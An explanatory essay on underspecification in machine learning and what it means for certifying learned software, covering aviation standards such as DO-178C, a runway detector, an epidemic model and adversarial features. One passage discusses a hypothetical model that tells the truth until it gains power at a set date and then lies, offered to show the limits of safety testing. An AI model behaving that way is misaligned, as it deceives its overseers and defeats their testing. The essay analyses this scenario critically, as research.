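# Underspecification and the Certification of Learned Systems

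## What certification asks of software, and how a learned model is made

Machine learning produces software by fitting a function to examples, whereas a conventional programmer writes the rules by hand. The examples rarely determine a single function, and many functions that match them can reach the same accuracy in ordinary tests but give different answers on other kinds of input. Researchers call a training procedure underspecified if it could return any of many such functions. Underspecification matters most for products that need approval before use, such as aircraft, because the approver vouches for behaviour that nobody has yet observed.

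The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. A certificate can therefore cover a product or the process used to make it. Which of the two it should cover is an open question for learned software. To understand why the question is difficult, one needs to know how conventional software is approved and how a learned model is made.

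### How conventional software earns approval

In civil aviation, certification work starts with the aircraft, before any code exists. Engineers list the aircraft's functions, work out how the failure of each would affect the people aboard, and put every failure into one of five classes. The classes and probabilities in the table below come from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for transport aeroplanes. The last column gives the software level that normally goes with each class, though a design with backups can change the assignment.

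| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest accepted average probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aeroplane | About 1 in 1,000,000,000 | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10,000,000 | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
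| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

Probabilities like these suit parts that wear out or break, but a mistake in a program is there from the first flight and takes effect whenever the inputs trigger it. The FAA still accepts exhaustive testing as a way to find such mistakes in simple systems. It acknowledges that this may be impossible for complex systems, so it accepts development assurance instead, which means planned and documented checking for errors in the requirements, the design and the code. The worse the possible failure, the more rigorous the checking has to be. A software level therefore measures how much checking the developer must do, not how often the code will fail.

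The usual standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the US standards association RTCA published in 2011. The FAA treats it as an acceptable route to approval, but not the only one. A developer who takes that route should meet every objective for the software's assigned level, according to the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017).

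*Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, reconstructs the argument implicit in DO-178C, level by level. At Level D, the developer shows that the software's high-level requirements comply with what the aircraft system needs, and that the finished program meets those requirements. Level C adds low-level requirements, detailed enough to code from, and checks on the source code, so developers start tracing individual lines at this level. At Level B, someone independent must carry out many of the checks, and the tests must exercise the decisions in the code. Everything Level A adds concerns confidence in what the lower levels have already established. Level E has no objectives.

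Suppose the software must warn the crew if the aeroplane is below 500 feet with the landing gear up. A low-level requirement expresses this as a comparison of stored values, a line or two of source code makes the comparison, and tests try it at 499, 500 and 501 feet. The developers record the links between all of these, so an auditor can trace the original requirement to the code, its tests and their results, or trace any line of code back to the requirement it implements. According to *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023), the links show that the code fulfils each requirement and contains nothing extraneous.

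All this establishes correctness, meaning that the program agrees with its requirements. Holloway and Graydon point out that correctness ensures safety here only because a separate safety process supplies the requirements and sets the software level. If a requirement would steer the aeroplane into danger, programmers following DO-178C will implement it as written.

Holloway and Graydon also found that the standard mixes objectives about the program with objectives about the processes behind it. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by aerospace, rail and car engineers, classes most current standards as process-based, meaning that completing a prescribed development process counts as the assurance. Even so, the FAA has long approved software only for specific products, and a developer who modifies approved software must analyse what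 the change affects and then do any verification the analysis shows is needed.

### How a training procedure produces a model

*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge et al., 2021) describes conventional software as deductive, because programmers write down its rules, and learned software as inductive, because a training procedure generates its rules from data.

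Durand and colleagues describe a program that finds the runway in a camera image so that other software can work out the aircraft's position. Xwing, the San Francisco company where Durand and Dubois worked, needed the program for an autonomous cargo aircraft it was developing. In an analysis that they label notional, Durand and colleagues class a missed runway as a major failure, which puts the detector at Level C. They allow it one failure in 10,000 approaches, which is a looser limit than the one in the table and is measured per approach instead of per flight hour.

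To build the dataset, annotators marked the runway's edges in photographs from real flights, and a rendering program supplied synthetic images. The team set aside 23,442 real and 5,000 synthetic images for training, 4,067 real images for validation (choosing between versions of the model), and 3,488 for the final test. No landing appears in both the training set and the final test set, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

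The next step is to choose the model class, the family of functions from which training will select one. Xwing used a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose result depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Each setting of the parameters gives a different function from images to runway corners. The team took a common shortcut and started with parameter values from earlier training on large collections of everyday photographs.

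The loss is a number that measures how wrong an answer is. For the runway detector, it combined the errors in a box around the runway and in the position of the corners. The optimiser is the algorithm that reduces the loss. At each step, it computes the loss on four images, adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would lower it, and moves on to the next four. The team allowed up to 90,000 steps and made the adjustments ten times smaller at three points during training.

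Parts of the training run depend on chance. A random-number generator typically sets the initial value of any parameter that is not already trained, the order of the images, and the blur, fog or rain that the training software adds to some images. The seed is the number that starts the generator. A second run produces the same model if it uses the same seed, data, software and hardware, and the software runs in a deterministic mode. Changing only the seed generally produces different parameters.

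The team kept the parameters from around step 50,000, when the loss on the validation images was lowest. Engineers then convert the model into a form that suits the aircraft's computer. The conversion can round the parameters slightly, so Durand and colleagues take the final measurements on the converted version. After that the model is frozen, meaning that nothing in it changes.

A little notation makes the later arguments easier to state. Write $A$ for the training procedure, $D$ for the data that go into it, $s$ for the seed and $f$ for the model that comes out:

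$$f = A(D, s).$$

$A$ covers the architecture, the data handling, the loss, the optimiser and their settings. The seed $s$ is technically another setting, but writing it separately makes it easy to ask what happens when only $s$ changes. In the runway example, $D$ includes the validation images because they influenced which parameters the team kept. $D$ excludes the 3,488 test images.

### What a held-out score supports

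The training distribution, $P$, is the population of cases from which the training data and the ordinary test data both come. If $\ell(f(x), y)$ is the loss when the model answers $f(x)$ and the right answer is $y$, then the expected loss of the model on that population is

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big].$$

Nobody can compute $R(f)$ exactly, since that would take every case in the population, so testers estimate it with a held-out test. They collect $n$ cases from $P$ that played no part in training, run the frozen model on them and average the loss. If the cases are independent draws, the estimate is right on average, and its typical error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as many cases halve the error.

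Both conditions are easy to break. Xwing's 3,488 test images came from nine flights, so they carry much less information than images from 3,488 separate landings would. A team that sees its test results, improves the model and tests again on the same images is indirectly training on them. Durand and colleagues guard against this by leaving the test images with a separate certification team, which never shows them to the developers.

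When the conditions hold, a good held-out score supports only the claim that the model will perform about as well, on average, on more cases of the same kind.

The average error does not show which images a detector fails on. A detector that is right on 99% of images may make its errors at random, or it may fail on every image with a low sun ahead, if such images make up 1% of the population. With every error counted equally, $R(f)$ is the same either way. The runway detector scored 0.89 out of 1 for its boxes and 0.99 for its corners on the validation images. Yet when Durand and colleagues estimated its failure rate across glide angles and distances from the runway, they got 5.8 failures per 1,000 approaches, 58 times the limit. The estimate is rough because they cut it short on purpose, to illustrate what an applicant can do after missing the target. The failures clustered further from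 the runway, so one remedy they suggest is to switch the detector on only within two nautical miles, where in their example it would meet the target.

The phrase "cases of the same kind" is equally restrictive. $R(f)$ gives no weight to inputs that never occur under $P$, so changing all of $f$'s answers on those inputs would not change $R(f)$. Distribution shift is a difference between the training distribution and the cases met in use. For example, if a phone app that names trees is trained and tested only on summer photographs, its score does not show how well it will do in January, when the leaves are gone. Xwing tried to keep the shift small by training on the runways of all 65 airports where its cargo airline flew, plus alternates for diversions, so that the aircraft would not meet an unfamiliar runway in service.

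A stress test checks a required behaviour that the held-out test does not measure. For the tree app, one could photograph the same oak against a brick wall, a hedge and a parked car, and check that the app names it the same way each time. The ordinary test photographs cannot show this if each tree appears in only one of them. But somebody has to think of the behaviour before they can test for it. A model can do exactly what its training rewarded without doing what its makers intended, as Tambon and colleagues note, and its held-out score may still look excellent.

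The score also applies to only one model. Running $A$ again with a new seed $s'$ produces another function with its own expected loss. The two functions may score equally well in summer but disagree about the oak in January.

These limits would matter less if an inspector could trace a learned model as auditors trace conventional code. Durand and colleagues explain that this fails because the parameters come from the data, not from requirements or physics, and which of them come into play depends on the input. A trace would have to link the requirements to the training images. They propose instead to treat the finished detector as a black box, much as inspectors treat hardware. This means keeping a record of the exact model and the test set, estimating the failure rate over the conditions of use, and judging the model on that estimate. They observe that many different models could come from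 the same data, and they consider records of how this one was made good internal practice but perhaps not critical to its certification.

The same observation could also support the opposite view. If many models fit the data, the fact that one passes is weak evidence about the next, and a maker who retrains every few months will keep producing new models.

Learned systems may differ for safety because the data leave their behaviour undetermined, though other researchers emphasise missing requirements, misleading data, opacity or later change. Another open question is whether the certificate should name $f$, the one function that will run on the aircraft, or $A$, the procedure that produced $f$ but could have returned a different function.

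## The case that undetermined behaviour sets learned systems apart

On this view, the difference between learned and conventional software that matters for safety is how much of the system's behaviour its developers determine. A programmer who writes a landing-gear warning determines what it will do at 499 feet and at 5,000 feet, even if no one tests it at those heights. Training a runway detector determines much less, because many different detectors would fit the team's images and reach its target score.

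The main source for the view is *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), a preprint by a team of 40 led by Alexander D'Amour of Google.

### The definition and the two claims

The preprint calls a machine-learning pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors with equally strong held-out performance in the training domain. A pipeline is a training procedure, and a predictor is a model. The journal version, by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), adds that the predictors must be distinct and that the pipeline covers validation as well as training. In symbols, let $R^*$ be the lowest expected loss the procedure can reach, and let $\varepsilon$ be a difference too small to matter. The procedure $A$ is underspecified if it could return many different functions $f$ with

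$$R(f) \le R^* + \varepsilon.$$

The property belongs to $A$. A frozen model is a single function, so it cannot be underspecified in this sense, however badly it behaves.

In a blog post about the work, *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour and Heller (2021) describe underspecification a little differently, as the gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and the ones the pipeline enforces. This definition is usefully narrower because it covers only differences between models that matter to someone. Two runway detectors that disagree only about pictures of television static would count as distinct predictors, but the disagreement would not fall within this gap, since nobody needs a runway detector to handle static.

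The team's theoretical claim is that a procedure that selects models only by held-out accuracy will return an arbitrary member of the near-optimal set. That set may well contain a model that behaves as its makers want, but nothing in the procedure favours it. D'Amour and Heller list the initial parameters, the order of the data and even the hardware among the things that can decide which model is returned, so the choice need not be evenly random. The team's empirical claim is that this is common in practice and affects behaviour that people care about, which they support with retraining experiments on image, language, medical and genomic models.

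D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, thinks the problem grew over the previous decade even as models became more accurate. A model that predicts very well has less room to differ from how the world works, but the gains in accuracy came from searching ever larger families of functions, and those families contained many more ways of scoring well than anyone had expected.

The theoretical claim is nearly true by definition, so its force depends on whether its condition holds in practice. The results of real training procedures depend on many things besides held-out accuracy, including the architecture and the starting parameters. Researchers use the term inductive bias for whatever leads a procedure to one solution rather than another that also fits the data.

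A counting argument in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) shows why some such preference is unavoidable. Suppose there are $n$ possible inputs and $k$ possible answers, and the training data give the right answer for $m$ of the inputs. Then $k^{n-m}$ functions match the data. For any input outside the data, those functions split evenly among the $k$ answers, with $k^{n-m-1}$ giving each one.

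Suppose a model must classify ten photographs as oak or not oak, and seven of them are labelled. Eight functions fit those labels, and for each of the other three photographs, half of them answer "oak". A held-out test on two of those three leaves two functions, which disagree about the last photograph. This count treats every function as equally likely, which no real training procedure does. It shows that the data alone don't determine the remaining answers, but it doesn't show that models in use are erratic.

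### An epidemic that early data cannot settle

The preprint's simplest example has no neural network in it. D'Amour and colleagues take the standard textbook model of an epidemic, which has two adjustable numbers. One is the transmission rate $b$, the number of people whom each infectious person infects per day while almost everyone is still susceptible. The other is $d$, the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. If $s$ is the share of the population still susceptible and $i$ the share currently infectious, then

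$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -b\,s\,i, \qquad \frac{di}{dt} = b\,s\,i - \frac{i}{d}.$$

Early on, $s$ is very close to 1, so the second equation becomes $di/dt \approx (b - 1/d)\,i$ and infections grow exponentially at the rate $b - 1/d$. We can estimate that difference from early case counts but almost nothing else, so any values of $b$ and $d$ with the same difference fit the counts equally well.

In a city of a million people with ten infectious cases on day 0 and growth of 0.1 a day, there will be about 200 cases on day 30 and 545 on day 40. A team could fit the model to the first 30 days, test it on the next ten, and get an excellent score with $d = 5$ and $b = 0.3$. It would get practically the same score with $d = 20$ and $b = 0.15$.

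The hospitals need to know how many people will be ill at once when the epidemic peaks. At the peak $di/dt = 0$, which happens when $s = 1/(bd)$. Write $r = bd$, the number of people whom one case infects in total while nearly everyone is susceptible. Dividing the second equation by the first gives

$$\frac{di}{ds} = -1 + \frac{1}{r s}.$$

Integrating from the start of the epidemic, where $s \approx 1$ and $i \approx 0$, gives $i = 1 - s + (\ln s)/r$. Putting in $s = 1/r$ then gives the height of the peak:

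$$i_{\text{peak}} = 1 - \frac{1 + \ln r}{r}.$$

| Days infectious ($d$) | Transmission rate ($b$) | $r = bd$ | Infectious on day 40 | Infectious at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.30 | 1.5 | About 545 | About 63,000 (6%) |
| 10 | 0.20 | 2 | About 545 | About 153,000 (15%) |
| 20 | 0.15 | 3 | About 545 | About 300,000 (30%) |

More early data would give a more precise estimate of the 0.1 but would still not determine $d$. The curves separate only once a noticeable share of the city has caught the disease, which is late for planning hospital beds. Until then, the fitted value of $d$ depends on the fitting algorithm, which starts from a guess at $d$ and adjusts both numbers until the curve matches the counts. The fitted value tends to stay close to that guess, whether the guess was near 5 or near 20.

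People often respond to this kind of disagreement by averaging the candidates. Averaging the 6% and 30% forecasts gives 18%, but the case counts do not favour that figure either. D'Amour compares the situation to a causal question that the available data cannot answer, where averaging contradictory answers rarely produces the right one. A doctor who knows how long patients stay infectious could settle the matter, but that knowledge comes from outside the data.

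The example also shows that whether the ambiguity matters depends on the use. All three rows of the table are equally good for forecasting next week's cases, so the ambiguity is harmless there.

### Same score, different weak points

In the epidemic the models differ about a distant future. D'Amour and colleagues also analyse a case in which a small change to the inputs is enough. They use a network simple enough for exact mathematics, called a random-feature model. An input $x$ passes through a layer of random weights $W$, which training never touches, and training adjusts only the weights $\tau$ that combine the results:

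$$f(x) = \tau^{\top}\sigma(Wx),$$

where $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. Two runs with different random draws, $W_1$ and $W_2$, give two models with the same expected error on the training distribution. The team then works out a small shift in the inputs that is tailored to $W_1$. It raises the first model's error, by an amount that depends on the size of the shift, and barely affects the second. With very many dimensions, two independent random draws have little in common, so a nudge in the direction that upsets one model mostly misses the weak points of the other.

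Because the shift is built around one particular model, the result shows only that models with equal held-out error can differ greatly in fragility. It does not indicate how often the weather or a new camera would happen to produce such a shift.

More data does not always remove the ambiguity. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, study language models, which assign probabilities to the next piece of text. Their toy language consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Its two rules are that the counts match and that no a follows a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the rule about order, so it never occurs in the training distribution, and a model with a perfect score could complete it in any way. We can still ask whether the model's completion makes the counts equal.

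Reizinger and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and gave it eight-letter prompts that break the order rule. Averaged over 20 seeds, it made the counts match 43.7% of the time, compared with zero before training. They then trained two more models, adding a loss term that encouraged this behaviour in one and discouraged it in the other. All three models reached the same minimal test loss but followed the counting rule at widely different rates. Since the test loss does not measure this behaviour, Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% to inductive bias.

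Real prompts seldom have a probability of exactly zero, so the paper also proves a version of the result for very rare prompts. This version concerns in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. For one family of artificial training data, it shows that a model can be arbitrarily close to the ideal one and still lack this ability on suitably long prompts. The proof establishes that such models exist, but not whether ordinary training would ever produce one. The 43.7% suggests that training favours some models over others, sometimes helpfully.

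### The retraining test

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from failures caused by a structural mismatch between training and use. To tell the two apart when a model fails, they train the same model several times, changing only something that should make no difference, usually the seed. They check that the copies score alike on the held-out test, then stress-test them all. If the copies fail differently, the data and the accuracy target did not determine that behaviour. If they all fail alike, there is another cause, such as a structural mismatch in which the most accurate model has to rely on a cue that fails in use.

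Suppose ten copies of the tree-naming app, trained with different random seeds, all score 95% on summer photographs. If their January scores range from 40% to 80%, some copies learned cues that still work in winter, and the random seed determined which ones did. If all ten score 40% in January, trying more seeds is unlikely to help, and the makers should examine their photographs.

Disagreement between the copies is better evidence than agreement. If every run of the epidemic model starts from $d = 5$, every run will forecast a peak of about 6%, although the case counts are equally consistent with a peak of 30%. A shared architecture or shared starting parameters could likewise make copies of a neural network agree. Agreement therefore shows that the whole procedure fixed the behaviour, and the data may have contributed little. D'Amour conjectures that many successful applications have far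 larger sets of equally good models than changing the seed reveals.

Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, bases a standard of evaluation on comparisons between models. The standard applies to models that serve as measuring instruments, such as one that infers temperature from other sensors. Žliobaitė calls such a measurement stable if the models produced by every legitimate version of the training process would give about the same reading for the same observation. Inspecting a single model cannot establish stability, because stability is a relation between models.

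To show how the standard can fail, Žliobaitė trained two linear models to infer air temperature from partly different sets of sensors and tested them on a later period. The models had similar errors, calibration and robustness to added noise, yet the gap between their readings changed systematically with the true temperature. Some disagreement was to be expected because the models had different inputs by design, which makes this a looser comparison than one between models that differ only in seed. Still, the result shows that two instruments can pass the same standard checks without being interchangeable.

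### From accuracy to safety

A program's source code, together with the compiler and the machine, determines what the program does on every input, tested or not. Training data and an accuracy target do not determine what a model does, because many models meet the target but differ in ways it does not measure. A good score therefore cannot be evidence about behaviour that nobody measured. D'Amour and Heller say there is no guarantee that the model will meet any requirement beyond accurate prediction on held-out data.

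Bayes's rule shows what this step assumes. Let $B$ be some unmeasured behaviour, say that the runway detector copes with low sun when no test image includes it. If detectors with and without $B$ are equally likely to reach the score, then

$$P(\text{score} \mid B) = P(\text{score} \mid \text{not } B) \quad\Rightarrow\quad P(B \mid \text{score}) = P(B),$$

and the score has taught us nothing about low sun. But the two probabilities need not be equal. Detectors that cope with low sun might also tend to be better detectors in general, in which case a high score would be some evidence for $B$. "Cannot be evidence" is therefore too strong as a general rule. It holds when the models under comparison are equally accurate, and how far it holds beyond that has to be found out by experiment.

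The argument also compares a program's finished source code with a model's training procedure, when the trained model would be the closer match. Once a model is frozen, its parameters determine its behaviour as completely as source code determines a program's. A defender can reply that a programmer had a reason for each line, which an auditor can check, whereas nobody chose the parameters one by one. I think that reply is fair, but it relies partly on the difficulty of reading a network, not only on undetermined behaviour.

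Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, draw the same conclusion for AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what people want. Two networks can perform equally well in training but compute their answers differently, and so behave differently in new situations. Most alignment methods work by changing the data, for example by further training on chosen examples or people's ratings of the model's answers, so they inherit this ambiguity. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that standard testing is not enough to assure the safety of widely deployed, generally intelligent systems, and they want researchers to study the structure inside the model as well. They acknowledge the opposing views that testing and adjustment may continue to be enough, and that the understanding they call for may be unattainable.

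### The strong thesis and the weaker claim

D'Amour and colleagues claim that undetermined behaviour is one important cause of failure in learned systems among several. This is weaker than the thesis that it is the defining property of learned systems for safety purposes, with every other difference secondary. They call underspecification "a key reason" for poor behaviour in use, and D'Amour says that the existence of many equally good models is no reason to abandon machine learning. As a remedy, he proposes more precise requirements, more knowledge of the subject, better data collection and explicit checks on behaviour.

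Press coverage made stronger claims. MIT Technology Review's *The way we train AI is fundamentally flawed* (2020) suggested that underspecification could be an even bigger problem than the mismatch between training data and the world. Its 2021 announcement of a talk by D'Amour, under the same title, added that there was no known cure. In the epidemic example, the obvious cure is to find out how long people stay infectious.

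Žliobaitė comes close to the strong thesis, but only for measurement. An ordinary thermometer's physical design determines what it responds to, whereas a learned thermometer gets its rule from the data and the training choices. Žliobaitė treats this as a difference in kind, but accepts that a model that fails the stability standard may still be very good for prediction or for supporting decisions. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues are further from the strong thesis. They give underspecification as one reason developers cannot foresee what a model will do, and argue that training could go wrong even if the data singled out the desired behaviour as the best solution.

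*AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article in Scientific American by the philosopher Marcus Arvan, comes closest to the strong thesis for language models. Arvan compares a model that tells the truth with one that tells the truth until it gains power at a set date and then lies. Both would give the same results on every test before that date, and there are infinitely many such pairs, so Arvan concludes that safety testing can offer only an illusion of success. The premise is right, but the conclusion also requires some reason to think that training would produce the second model with a probability worth worrying about. Arvan also holds that society should handle AI as it handles people, with policing and incentives, which gives little reason to think the problem is unique to learned systems.

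Philosophers of science have long known the general point as the underdetermination of theory by data. *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) applies it to machine learning, arguing that infinitely many models fit any amount of data and that, for any given prediction, some of those models make it. The same is true in physics, so a defender of the strong thesis would have to argue that the difference is one of degree. A physicist's theory has to fit with a great deal of other knowledge, which rules out most of its rivals, while a network with millions of free parameters may be constrained by little beyond its test score. That is plausible, but the difference then depends on how much else constrains the model, which varies from one learned system to the next.

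The essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* identifies a related problem, "generalization without room for mistakes", as the fundamental difficulty. Developers need an AI system to refuse catastrophically dangerous options, but they cannot safely test this by offering it a real one. This problem would remain even if every training run produced the same model.

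## Other accounts: missing requirements, misleading data, opacity and later change

If a training procedure returned the same model on every run, whatever the seed, hardware or data order, there would be no underspecification as D'Amour and colleagues define it. Fixing the seed would not achieve this, because another seed would still have given a different model. Engineers and regulators have proposed other accounts of what sets learned systems apart. For each, the question is whether the problem it identifies would remain even if every run gave the same model.

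### Requirements that nobody can write

Engineers often turn to machine learning because they cannot write the rule they need. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a runway detector. No text or diagram could cover every way a runway might look to a camera in all weather and light, so developers instead collect images, perhaps millions, in the hope that these will complete the requirement. On this account, an auditor cannot trace the finished model to its requirements because the most important ones do not exist.

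Delseny and colleagues show how the attempt to write requirements fails. Merriam-Webster defines a pedestrian as "a person going on foot", which leaves out anyone in a wheelchair. A car maker could write "person" instead, but would then have to define a person, and the dictionary offers only "human". Each definition replaces one word with another, and none describes the concept in terms of pixels. Delseny and colleagues accept that every definition outside mathematics has this weakness, but they think it shows up most where learning works best, in tasks with a wide gap between the concept in the requirement and the data the machine receives.

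An ordinary component has a written specification, but according to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples. Nobody can collect an example of every possible input, so this specification is always incomplete. Between the examples, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between two training examples should get an answer between theirs. The National Academies note that some learning algorithms have trouble with this. The assumption is also little help with, for example, a kind of vehicle that did not exist when the developers collected their data.

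A requirement could still be missing if every training run gave the same model. The single detector would still treat a wheelchair user in some way, and there would be no written requirement for judging whether that was right. Underspecification can also occur when no requirement is missing. In Reizinger and colleagues' toy language, two short rules state the requirement completely, yet models with equal test loss differed in how often they followed one of them.

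Even with a complete requirement, developers would need a way to check it on inputs that nobody had tested. This weakens the argument that missing requirements are still the more basic problem because a complete requirement would let developers reject every bad model, however many the procedure might return. The National Academies report that formal methods, which prove properties of a program mathematically, cover only narrow kinds of disturbance and do not scale to large networks, so verification has to rely on testing. For example, a developer with a perfect definition of a pedestrian would still have to test the detector on a sample of streets.

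Some requirements can be written at another level. The National Academies suggest listing the scenarios a system will meet and specifying how much training data each one needs and how that data should vary. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out that requirements such as avoiding collisions are about objects and the distances between them, not pixels. They would concentrate assurance on the whole vehicle, with a monitor on the learned controller and a verified safe controller ready to take over. They too hold that nobody can completely specify the behaviour of the learned part by itself.

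### Data that reward the wrong cue

Doctors often mark suspicious moles with violet ink. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) examined how the ink affects a neural network approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 images of skin growths. The researchers photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, which are dangerous skin cancers, before and after marking them with ink. They also cropped the marked photographs to remove the ink. The counts below are calculated from the study's percentages.

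| Photographs | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Harmless moles flagged (of 107) |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 |

The moles were the same throughout, so the ink caused the more than threefold rise in false alarms. The study suggests that ink may have been more common on the melanomas in the training images, but it did not test this. Cropped images gave better results than uncropped images of unmarked skin, so the network may also have been reacting to other things around the mole.

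A short calculation shows why a network would learn this. Suppose that doctors had marked 60% of the melanomas in the training images and 10% of the harmless moles, and that within each group the ink had nothing to do with how the mole looked. By Bayes's rule, ink then multiplies the odds of melanoma by

$$\frac{P(\text{ink} \mid \text{melanoma})}{P(\text{ink} \mid \text{harmless})} = \frac{0.6}{0.1} = 6.$$

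If a mole's appearance alone suggests a one-in-seven chance of melanoma, the ink raises that chance to one in two. That estimate is correct for the training distribution but badly wrong in a clinic where a nurse marks every mole. This mismatch is a structural conflict, which D'Amour and colleagues distinguish from underspecification. A network that ignored the ink would do worse on the held-out test, and each retraining would reproduce the fault.

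If the look of a mole is enough to identify it with certainty, ink adds no information. Models that used ink and models that ignored it could then score equally well, and the fault would instead be a case of underspecification. The study tested only one network, so its results fit either explanation. The retraining test would help to distinguish them.

Networks also pick up misleading cues that people cannot see. An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, with a change too small to notice that makes a network answer wrongly. Many researchers had treated such examples as aberrations. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that they exploit real patterns in the data. They define a feature as any function $g$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. If the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, a feature is useful when it tends to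 agree with the label, and robust when it still does so after the worst small change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\big[y\,g(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y\,g(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

Ordinary training rewards usefulness and takes no account of robustness, so a network will use fragile features wherever they help.

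To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues altered a whole training set. They might change a photograph of a dog imperceptibly until a trained network classed it as a cat, then relabel it "cat". The new labels looked wrong to a person. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. In one version, they gave all the images in each class the label of one fixed other class, so visible features pointed to the wrong answer. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the new network still got 43.7% right, where guessing would give 10%. A network trained with randomly chosen new labels got 63.3%, and one trained on the original data got 95.3%. A little visible information can leak into the random version, so the fixed version is better evidence that the invisible changes contain information that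 helps identify what is in a photograph.

This would explain why adversarial examples transfer. A change designed to fool one network often fools others, even those with different architectures and separately drawn training data. If the fragile features belong to the data, separate networks will tend to learn the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues tested five architectures and found that the better an architecture learned from the altered images, the more often changes designed for the original network also fooled a network of that architecture trained on unaltered images.

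Transfer is the opposite of what happened in D'Amour and colleagues' random-feature model, where a shift tailored to one model barely affected the other. If separately trained networks share a weakness, the random seed did not cause it. Some weaknesses are not shared, however. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer and from which no network can learn to classify well. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) questions how alien the fragile features are, arguing that they depend on the same underlying patterns as the robust ones, but this does not refute the explanation of transfer.

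Models can also share a weakness that accuracy does not require. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple problem with many perfectly accurate solutions, at least one of which is also perfectly robust. Training with any standard loss leads to a fragile solution, and only training against worst-case changes finds the robust one. Every copy retrained with a standard loss would fail in the same way, as in a structural conflict, even though the data allowed a robust solution.

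### Parameters that cannot be read as reasons

Some engineers think the real difference between learned systems and those programmed by hand is that nobody can read a learned model and find out why it does what it does. If a programmer had written a rule that ink means melanoma, a reviewer could have deleted that line of code. In a network, the same rule is spread over a great many parameters.

Delseny and colleagues define understanding a system as being able to work out what it will do without running it. An engineer can often do this for a short program, but not for a large network. Vidot and colleagues list the people in aviation who may need an explanation: the designer, the authorities, the pilot, and the investigator after an incident. A designer looking for a bug needs a different explanation from a pilot deciding whether to trust an output.

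Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a model relies on features people cannot perceive, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. An explanation that mentions only ears and tails, for example, would leave out much of what the model used. On their view, making models interpretable requires changing how they are trained, so better tools for explaining them may not be enough.

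Opacity and underspecification can each occur without the other. A procedure that always returned the same network would return one that was just as hard to read. Žliobaitė's two learned thermometers were linear formulas that anyone could read, and the epidemic model has only two adjustable numbers, yet both cases involve underspecification. But opacity makes underspecification harder to deal with. If inspectors could read a model, they could find out which of the possible solutions the training run had produced.

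Hand-written software can be opaque too. Delseny and colleagues recall the expert systems of the 1990s, which reasoned from explicit if-then rules. A specialist could read and correct any one rule, but there were so many, and the way the program selected them was so obscure, that users could not follow how it reached a decision. This kind of opacity grows with size and complexity, and learning can quickly produce very large and complex systems.

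Inspectors can also find some problems without examining a model's parameters. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that used snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear. To find such shortcuts, they want better explanation tools and stress tests that change the background, which don't require access to the parameters. The ink study used both methods, and its heat maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect the output, highlighted the blue marks.

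### Systems that change after release

A conventional program changes only when its developers update it. Some learned systems keep learning while in use, so the system in service may differ from the one an inspector approved. One might expect official definitions of AI to depend on this difference, since they have to distinguish the software that needs special treatment.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. It adds that systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment". The EU's AI Act uses nearly the same words. SCL's *European Commission publishes draft guidelines on AI system definition* quotes the Act's statement that a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" means that a model that never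 changes can still qualify. The OECD also counts knowledge-based approaches among AI techniques, so its definition does not separate learned software from software whose rules people wrote.

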